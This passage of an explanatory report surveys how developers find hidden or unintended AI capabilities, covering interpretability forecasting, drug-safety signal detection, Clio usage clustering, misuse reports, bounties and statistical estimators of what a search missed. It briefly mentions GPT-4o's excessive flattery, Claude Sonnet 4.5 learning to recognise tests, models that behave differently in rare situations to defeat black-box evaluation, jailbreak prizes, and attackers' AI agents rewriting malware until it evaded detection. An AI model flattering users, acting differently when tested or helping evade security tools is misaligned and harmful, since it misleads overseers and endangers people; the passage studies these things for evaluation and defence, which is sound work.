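A network can have some abilities before ordinary prompts bring them out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When they adjusted the activations to add more blue, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt worked at about the same time, so a tester would not have needed access to the activations to find the ability.

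A similar gap appeared with photographs of faces. After two million training steps, a model trained without any images of women with hats still could not produce them from ordinary prompts, but it could when researchers changed its activations.

Baherwani and colleagues later found a related effect in language models. They took a model that had just learned a task and copied some of its attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, into the version saved just before it learned the task. This often brought out most of the ability in the earlier version. The method requires a later version that can already do the task, so it cannot give advance warning of the ability.

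Billa found that probes could extract correct answers from small models before the models could produce them. Billa also looked for a more general warning sign by measuring how many independent directions the activations use. The measure is 8 if activity is spread evenly over eight directions and 1 if it is all in one direction. In every case, the measure fell sharply early in training and then recovered. For hard tasks, the low point always came before the model learned the task. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, it came about 49,000 steps before the model learned a logic task.

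This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the main experiments, the fall came within the first 1,000 steps for every task, so it was bound to precede any ability the model learned late. A useful warning sign would also have to be absent when no new ability was coming.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked how nine models performed on 91 simple tasks during training. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. They usually learned tasks that combined several skills after the skills those tasks needed. The researchers could also predict the learning curve of a combined task by comparing the activations for different tasks, without testing the model on the combined task throughout training. But they calculated these activations only from prompts that the model had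 answered correctly, so the method does not work for a task the model cannot yet do.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, recorded predictions before collecting the data. In 30 small language models, the formation of one internal component predicted the order in which the models would learn to continue repeated sequences. The typical warning came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. In another artificial language, however, the same component formed for a different reason and gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. A stricter rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Howe had to know the ability and its mechanism beforehand, so the method gives early warning of a capability that has already been identified.

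### Has either approach found a capability first?

There seems to be no well-documented case of forecasting or inspection revealing an important, unanticipated capability before people found it by using or testing the model, though companies may have unpublished examples. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually work out how a finished model performs a task, then look for signs of that mechanism in earlier saved versions.

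Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing models' internals "could have hypothetically flagged" the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. They also note that Anthropic used such comparisons to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely, during training, to recognise tests. Both examples involve tendencies rather than capabilities.

Comparing internals is probably the more promising way to find unexpected capabilities, because nobody has to name a task first. But a feature can only show up if some of the text activates it, and even then it may not indicate how good the model is. For example, a developer who found a feature for chess notation would still need to test the model in games to learn whether it plays like a beginner or a strong club player.

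People can also find it hard to agree on whether a discovery was unexpected. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that models and their training data are so large that it is very difficult to say which capabilities are surprising. Forecasts written down beforehand would help, as they did in Howe's experiments. GPT-4o's skill at chess could be used to test inspection as well as open-ended search. Researchers who knew nothing of the chess results would see only the model's activations. If they suggested testing it on game records, that would be good evidence that inspection can find a latent capability before users do.

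## What can be learned once a model is in use?

Even together, tests, forecasts and inspections will miss some capabilities, and developers then have to learn about them from how people use the model. Drug regulators have the same problem and keep collecting evidence on medicines long after approving them.

### Side effects that trials miss

Drug trials are too small and too short to reveal every effect. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. According to the FDA, patients in ordinary care are also generally more varied than trial participants, are more likely to have other illnesses or take other medicines, and often use a drug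 for longer.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) measured how often new risks emerge after a drug is approved. They followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and official safety communications. Seventy-one of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events, and the first typically came 4.2 years after approval. Most of the discoveries changed how doctors used a drug, and only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

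The FDA grants accelerated approval on earlier evidence than usual, and drugs approved this way had a rate of later safety events 2.2 times that of other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs (69%) approved from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, typically after 2.2 years. This percentage is not comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32%, because it also includes ordinary new warnings on the label. Still, an AI developer who shortens testing to release a model sooner should probably plan to watch it more closely afterwards.

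### The proportional reporting ratio

Reports about individual patients are the most common reason drug companies update their safety labels. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system for analysing and publishing such reports on all the products it regulates, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The FDA conceded that its older, fragmented systems had created blind spots.

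One report proves little, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, described a simple way to find patterns in thousands of reports. They compared how large a share of a drug's reports mention a particular problem with the same share for other drugs:

PRR = (*a* / (*a* + *b*)) / (*c* / (*c* + *d*))

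Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention the problem, and *b* is the number that don't. *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports on one drug mention liver damage, compared with 100 of 20,000 reports on the rest. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 6. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) gives a method for calculating the 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 4 to 9, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

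Evans and colleagues investigated a combination if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and it is about 97 in the liver example. Applying these thresholds to 15 new drugs in the British database produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the disease itself, and 17%, or about 80, needed further investigation. The high share of known side effects shows that the method can detect real ones.

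A ratio of 6 does not mean that the drug makes liver damage six times as likely. The 1,000 reports could come from 10,000 patients or 10 million, and the ratio would be the same. The FDA warns that nobody can calculate how common a side effect is from its reports, which also include duplicates.

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% went unreported. At that rate, 30 reports of liver damage would represent 500 cases. Under-reporting distorts the ratio only if the unreported share varies between problems or between drugs. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants, points out that people may report dramatic problems more readily than dull ones.

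Publicity can distort the reports even more. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the national centre received an average of six reports a month before the news media covered the switch, and 79 a month while television was covering it. Some patients may have recognised a real problem only after seeing the news. Others probably blamed the drug for ordinary symptoms, or felt worse because they expected to. In an earlier New Zealand case, described in *The Nocebo Effect*, reports about a thyroid medicine rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months after the manufacturer changed the tablet's colour, size and taste but not its active ingredient.

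Publicity about one drug can also hide a problem with another. If a scare about a different medicine added 1,000 reports of liver damage to the database, the share for "all other drugs" would rise from 0.5% to 5.2%, and the ratio in the example would fall from 6 to 0.6. The European Medicines Agency calls this masking and cautions that the absence of a signal does not rule out a link between a drug and a problem.

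### Grouping conversations by topic

A company that hosts its own model can learn much more than a drug regulator, because it has the conversations themselves and can count them. But there are far too many for people to read, and reading them would intrude on users' privacy. Anthropic's answer was Clio, a tool in which AI models read the conversations and staff see only summaries of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

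1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The software drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any that still contain private information.
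5. The software arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings, which staff can browse.

Researchers can use Clio without listing the uses in advance, so it is a form of open-ended search. It is also cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. When the researchers ran it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test shows Clio can recover broad topics, but it is weaker evidence that Clio can find rare or strange uses, which are more likely to reveal an unknown capability.

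In a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the tool, also lists less obvious uses, including dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry".

These clusters show what people ask the model to do, but not whether it can do it. For example, a cluster of requests to name the author of an anonymous text would not show whether Claude's answers were right. A developer could add a second question about each conversation, such as whether the user confirmed the answer was correct or seemed surprised by it. Clusters with many surprised users would be good candidates for a proper test.

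For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. It found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam this way. Checking conversations individually would have missed the network, because no single conversation broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues also compared Clio's ratings with those of Anthropic's existing misuse detectors. The ratings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the detectors often missed sexually explicit material when users asked to have it translated.

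Anthropic came closest to using Clio to find unintended capabilities in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this feature to look for "emergent capabilities and harms we might have missed". Tamkin and colleagues write that this helped the company refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but they mention no unexpected capability in their description of the launch. Clio is therefore a plausible way to find such capabilities, but it has no published success so far.

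A version of the reporting ratio might help. Suppose 60 of 100,000 conversations with a new model ask it to identify an author, compared with 20 of 200,000 with the old one. The ratio is again 6, which suggests that users have noticed something the new model does better. A popular blog post could produce the same increase, as television did with venlafaxine, so the developer would still need to test the model. Unlike a drug regulator, the developer would know the total number of conversations.

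### Letting outside researchers ask the questions

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and published the results of a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes projects by groups at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 but saw only summaries. Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that could help with misuse, but it could not block inconvenient findings.

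The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. For METR, Anthropic chose a period that included a model release, so that METR could compare use before and after. METR's early results suggest that newer models save people more time. None of the three groups was looking for unknown capabilities, but a before-and-after comparison would suit that purpose well.

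The pilot also showed how easily the method can mislead. The model answers the researcher's question even when a conversation contains no basis for an answer. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, they will get a list of problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company discarded one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading clusters. The outside groups could practise on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users do more serious work. A capability search would have the same weakness, because a model asked to find surprising abilities would probably report them even where there were none.

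Privacy protections also remove some of the most useful evidence. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations and the sample contains 250,000, a use must make up at least one conversation in 5,000 to appear. A skill that only one user in a million has discovered would not appear. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, after privacy specialists at Imperial College London managed to link one cluster to a popular open-source project. They could not identify any users, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how attackers might extract private information from summaries like these. Anthropic also withheld clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. Leaving these out of the publication was sensible, but those users may know the most about what the model can do. The company's safety staff therefore need a separate search with lower thresholds, as Anthropic already has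 for misuse.

### Reports of misuse

Investigations of misuse start with people trying to do harm, and can reveal what a model contributes to a complete operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud and surveillance to biology. In one case, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used AI agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malicious software. When a product could detect it, the agents rewrote the software until it went undetected. People still chose the targets and refined the workflow.

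Almost all of these cases involved Anthropic's less powerful models, which suggests that a developer cannot assume a model is harmless because a stronger one exists. The exception was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. The pattern does not show that the strongest models would have been less useful to attackers, since Anthropic gives them extra safeguards.

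The most important change was in how attackers organised the work. In November 2025, Anthropic described software that a suspected state-sponsored group used to run attacks largely through AI agents. By September 2026, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including individuals working alone, was using a similar arrangement. An analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for computer misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated AI models rather than for their technical skill.

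These reports cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable, and the 832 accounts belong only to people it caught. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, adds that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses even this partial view of private use and has to rely on what users choose to publish. A company that rents out computers to run open models may see some of this use, but because it did not train the model, it may have no reason to look for unintended capabilities.

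Hosted models can also be hard to monitor. Users can lie about their purpose or divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them to several companies' models. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot reliably infer what users intend, find a single extreme case or prove that a behaviour is absent. Business customers may have contracts that stop the developer from keeping or analysing their conversations, so their most valuable uses may be among those the developer sees least.

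### Paying people to report what they find

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. AI companies have adapted the idea, but mostly to test their safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry safety challenge. A prize like this is a targeted evaluation. It attracts people who are good at getting past refusals and gives them little reason to report capabilities nobody asked about.

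A bounty for unknown capabilities would need different rules. Submissions would have to pass the same checks as results from the developer's own search, including a comparison with staff's earlier forecasts to judge whether the capability was surprising. The developer would also need a private channel for hazardous findings and would have to pay enough to make reporting worthwhile.

Checking the claims could cost more than the prizes. If 1,000 people submitted mistaken claims and an expert at $150 an hour took 15 minutes to reject each one, the bill would be $37,500, more than the estimated $32,700 for a month-long screen of a new model. Requiring each claim to include a short test that software can rerun would remove many bad claims before an expert saw them, but it would also exclude abilities that are hard to score.

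Offering bounties also does not reliably separate helpful finders from harmful ones, because someone who collects a reward can still exploit the discovery for profit. According to Anthropic's September report, one criminal claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

### New abilities from the same weights

Even a perfect search for capabilities at release would eventually go out of date. A published model's weights do not change, but people keep finding new ways to use them. They connect the model to new tools, write better prompts, and build agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model plan a long task, act on it and check the results. Any task that becomes feasible this way is a new capability of the model, or of the model and its tools together.

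Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure the size of such gains. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so they asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the amount needed to train a model that matches its improved score without the new technique. If a search tool raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model without the tool would need five times as much training computation to reach 55%, the gain is 5.

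Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

| Technique | Gain on the tests where it helped | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | The same |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
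| An agent framework for programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and using a trained checker to choose one | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are rough and now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues calculated most of the gains from other researchers' results and ran no experiments of their own. The techniques helped mainly with particular kinds of task, whereas more training tends to help with almost everything. For example, an agent framework with a gain of 10 on programming problems does not improve the model's chemistry the way ten times as much training would.

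The cost of improving a model may matter more than the exact gains. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model of that size, those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000. So although only a few companies could afford to train such a model, many people could afford to improve one if they had the weights.

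More recent measurements compare test scores directly. The gains range from 76 points, which Leviathan and colleagues got on one task by repeating the prompt, to 0.3 points, which McFadyen and colleagues got on a medical test by raising the token limit. Such methods still improve scores, but the gains vary too much between tasks for a developer to apply one correction to every result.

Some of these gains also shrink over time, because developers build successful techniques into later models. For example, users once had to know to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but models now do it by default. A new technique may therefore expose more capabilities in an older model than in the latest one, and older models often stay in use for years, especially if their weights are public.

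Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The size of the buffer is hard to set because it depends on future inventions. A developer can also keep the tasks that a model narrowly failed and run them again whenever an important new tool or framework appears. If a model failed a 30-step task because it lost track of its work at step 20, a framework with better memory would be an obvious reason to retest it.

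### Are users better at finding capabilities?

Users found most of the well-known surprises, including step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 and the authorship skill in Claude Opus 4.7. This somewhat overstates users' share of discoveries, because capabilities that developers find in testing usually appear in the release documents and so don't come as surprises. But users also have far more conversations with a model than a developer can test. If an ability appears in one conversation in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 varied tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If a million people have ten conversations each, it will appear ten times on average.

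Someone also has to recognise the ability and tell the developer. If users failed to report 94% of what they saw, as in the drug studies, ten appearances would produce 0.6 reports on average, and the chance of getting at least one would be about 45%. Nobody knows the real reporting rate for AI models, but it is probably lower among people who profit from keeping a discovery secret.

Users also know things that developers don't. Kelsey Piper had her own unpublished writing and a record of earlier models' failures, and few testing teams would have had either. Developers have better access to the model. They can test versions that don't refuse, train copies on particular tasks and compare internal activations. They also have an incentive to find hazards before release, when it is easiest to respond. The two groups are likely to miss different things, so a developer gains more by combining users'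 findings with its own than by trying to match users with a larger testing budget.

This is a good argument for staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence accumulates. The early users should be varied. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that wanted to repair software, which made sensible use of its security skills but was a poor way to discover what else it could do. A stage designed for discovery would also include teachers, chemists, musicians and people who enjoy breaking things, and give them time to explore and an easy way to report surprises.

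Each stage also needs a rule, set in advance, for what finding would delay the next one. Without such a rule, commercial pressure will probably determine when the next stage begins. The length of each stage matters too, but drug data offer little guidance on it. The median of 4.2 years reported by Downing and colleagues is longer than most AI models remain current, so a developer cannot wait for a comparable record and has to keep monitoring after general release.

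The order of release stages matters most for open weights, because a developer cannot recall them. Hosting the model for several months before publishing its weights would let users find many of its abilities while the developer could still respond. The developer would still have to test for itself which abilities further training could bring out.

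## How complete can a search be?

Neither testers nor users can try everything, but a developer can still estimate how much a search has missed. If a search finds nothing, the developer can estimate an upper limit on how common a capability is, and if it finds many capabilities, they can help indicate what remains to be found. The calculations are simple, but it is much harder to know what the results apply to.

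### When nothing turns up

The limit given earlier for failed attempts applies to any event. If the event doesn't occur in *n* trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Suppose 10,000 trials of a model show no sign of a dangerous ability. The upper limit on how often it appears is then 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times in similar ways, that limit still allows 30,000 events. The real number may well be zero, but 10,000 trials cannot show it. Lowering the limit to one event in 100 million uses would take 300 million clean trials. These would cost $6 million at two cents each, the price used earlier for a simple attempt in the month-long screen.

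The rule assumes that the tester notices the event every time it occurs. If an automatic judge misses half of all successes, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the uses the tester wants to draw conclusions about. Repeats of one prompt are often not independent.

### Kinds seen once or twice

An open-ended search usually finds many abilities, but the tester also needs to know how many it missed. Suppose a developer holds 1,000 varied conversations with a model, and the model may show one or more abilities in each. The conversations reveal 400 different abilities, of which 60 appear in only one conversation and 30 appear in exactly two.

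The chance that the next probe shows something new is about

*f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* is the number of probes. Here it is 60/1,000, or 6%. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, so it is known as the Good–Turing estimate. To see why it works, pick any of the 1,000 probes and pretend it came last. It would have shown something new only if it contained a kind that appears in no other probe. At most 60 probes do, and the next probe will probably be much like the others. With these counts, chance could make the estimate wrong by about two percentage points in either direction.

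The method has strong theoretical support. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts a proof that one version, which estimates how common every kind is, does nearly as well as a method that is given the true list of frequencies but not which frequency belongs to which kind.

Anne Chao, another statistician, proposed a minimum for the total number of kinds in 1984:

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *S* is the number of kinds found so far and *f*₂ is the number seen twice. The example gives 400 + 60²/(2 × 30) = 460. Statisticians call the formula Chao1 when each probe shows exactly one kind, and Chao2 when a probe can show several, as it can here.

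The formula compares how many rare kinds appear once with how many appear twice. If every rare kind turns up once per 1,000 probes on average, then in 1,000 probes each has a 37% chance of never appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and an 18% chance of appearing twice. The number of kinds that appear once would be about double the number that appear twice, which fits the counts of 60 and 30. About as many kinds would never appear as appear once, which suggests that 60 are missing. This estimate is a minimum because some kinds may be far rarer. An ability that shows up in one conversation in ten million would almost certainly not appear in either count.

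So the developer has found at most about 87% of the kinds, although 94% of further probes would show nothing new. The 87% gives every kind equal weight, while the 94% depends on how often each kind appears. Neither measures hazard well, because one rare ability could matter more than the other 459 together.

The same counts can be used to estimate the cost of continuing. To find a share *G* of the estimated total, the developer needs roughly this many more probes:

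(*n* × *f*₁ / (2*f*₂)) × ln(*f*₀ / ((1 − *G*) × *T*))

where *f*₀ is the estimated number of missing kinds, here 60, and *T* is the estimated total, here 460. Reaching 95% would take about 960 more probes, and reaching 99% about 2,570. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, so the second figure is less reliable.

Elicitation has the same problem as the search for tasks, since nobody has a full list of prompts either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's method to estimate how many distinct prompt changes a search has yet to try, and also treats the estimate as a minimum.

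### Overlap between two teams

Two teams that search independently provide another estimate. If one team finds *a* kinds, the other finds *b*, and *c* kinds are on both lists, the total is about

*a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose one team finds 200 kinds of unintended capability and a second finds 150, with 100 in common. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so its 150 are probably about half of all kinds, which puts the total at about 300. Together the teams have found 250, so about 50 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many of them turn up in a second catch. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) notes that software engineers have used the overlap between inspectors' findings to estimate how many faults a program contains.

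The estimate is too low if both teams find the same easy things. If another 300 kinds are too hard for either team to bring out, the formula still gives 300. Searches run by copies of one AI model are especially prone to this underestimate.

False hits, by contrast, raise the estimate, since two teams seldom make the same mistake. Two of the COVID-19 drug screens described earlier tested the same collection of compounds and reported 25 and 20 top hits, with two in common. The formula gives 250 active drugs. One more match would have cut that to 167, and many of the hits may have been false. Teams should therefore retest their hits before they compare lists.

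### Software testing as species discovery

Fuzzing tests software by having one program generate huge numbers of inputs for another and watch for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to surveying insects in a rainforest. Each input is a captured insect, and its path through the program's code is its species. A path that ends in a crash counts as a separate species, so the chance of finding a new kind of crash is at most the chance of finding any new path.

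Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many web browsers use to read images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

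After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and no crashes, and Chao's formula put the total at 5,408. If that total is right, the fuzzer had already found about 91% of the paths after 12 hours, and the estimate at that point, about 6,370, was too high. Chao's minimum can therefore exceed the true total. The likely reason is that AFL does not sample at random. It keeps inputs that reach new code and makes variants of them, so a path that is rare early in the run may become common later.

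Later tests found much larger errors. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) ran 30 week-long campaigns on each of six programs and counted how many blocks of code the fuzzer reached. On the video program ffmpeg, the fuzzer had reached an average of 15,296 blocks after one day, and the total estimated with Chao's formula was 17,237. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had reached 22,555. On the image program jasper, the estimate after 15 minutes was 11,213 blocks, but a week of fuzzing reached only 4,584.

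Liyanage and colleagues also examined published week-long runs on 32 programs and found that the number of branches reached had levelled off in only one. When they simulated programs with a known total, the estimates came within 3% once the search was nearly complete. But until the fuzzer had made about a tenth of the attempts it would need to finish, the estimates contained almost no information about the total. They are therefore of limited help in deciding when to stop, because they become reliable only when little is left to find.

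Nobody has yet fixed these estimation errors. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test whether the errors arise because fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, by comparing them with fuzzers that choose inputs at random. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), much the same group fitted six statistical distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution gave no better estimates of total reachable coverage than the older methods did.

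Open-ended searches of AI models adapt in a similar way. Automated Capability Discovery, for instance, shows its scientist model some of the earlier tasks and discards new ones that are too similar. Nearly every task it keeps therefore appears only once, so Chao's formula would give meaningless estimates. To get usable ones, a developer should run a separate batch of probes without feedback and count the repeats before discarding any.

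### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer who already knows which behaviour to look for can learn more from a small test set by measuring each prompt's chance of producing it, since two prompts that both fail once may have very different chances of success. The developer can run each prompt many times or read the probability the model assigns to a particular output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the highest of these probabilities to predict what would happen with many more prompts.

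Let *Q*(*n*) be the success probability of the best prompt that a developer would expect to find among *n*. The forecast assumes that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* come from fitting the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, or 10^−4, and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries, or 10^−3. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will shrink by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The best of 100,000 prompts would then work about 2% of the time.

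Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast how the best of 90,000 would do, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that accurate. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

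With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 0.5% could mean anything from 0.05% to 5%, and more than a quarter of the forecasts missed even that range. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes less work than checking whether a reply would help someone. In a smaller test that used sampled replies instead, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time. The largest extrapolation covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, but a popular model may receive millions of times more prompts than any test set contains.

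Researchers can also make rare events easier to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single attempt can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B produced only its most likely reply, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it tried each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The 74% figure may be inflated, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

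Making 10,000 attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues adjusted each model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular reply, each instance of that reply counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. This let them estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 attempts. The results agreed with ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many attempts.

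Both studies measured a tendency, how often refusals fail, but the same methods should also work for rare successes at difficult tasks. The developer must name the behaviour first, so no version of either method can forecast an ability that nobody has thought of.

### What the numbers describe

All these estimates apply to the inputs that the tester sampled. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the meaning of *f*₁/*n* depends on the sampling distribution. If the data are fuzzer inputs, it is the chance that the fuzzer's next input shows something new. If the data are reports from people trying the software before release, it is roughly the share of users who will meet a fault that nobody has reported.

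Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas present the second figure as an upper limit for a developer deciding whether to release, but the figure is an upper limit only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true figure just 53% of the time. A developer who wants a reliable upper limit needs to add a margin for random variation.

Estimates of how often a model does something rare can depend heavily on which prompts are sampled. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated in stages how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Working in stages means the tester doesn't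 have to wait for the rarest replies to occur by chance, and the researchers needed as few as 200 tests. But their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they caution against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with earlier models and have a new model write the next reply. Their predictions of how often misbehaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and some were off by a factor of about ten. Even if the roughly 1.3 million conversations they analysed had shown no misbehaviour, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper bound of about 230 cases in 100 million conversations.

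This approach is particularly weak at finding unknown capabilities, because old conversations contain only what people thought was worth asking older models. Few users will have kept asking a model to name anonymous authors if it always got them wrong. Once a new model can do it, people hear about it and many more of them ask.

Attackers' prompts are even less like a random sample, because an attacker who finds a one-in-a-billion prompt can use it every time and share it with others.

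*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that behaves differently in situations that make up a small share ε of the tests. It proves that testers who see only inputs and outputs cannot reliably judge the model's safety with *m* tests unless *m* × ε is well above 1. For example, if the situation arises in one test in 100,000, running 10,000 tests gives an *m* × ε of only 0.1. Choosing each test in light of earlier results does not remove this limit. Access to the model's internals can remove it, but helps least when nobody knows what to look for.

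#### How big is one capability?

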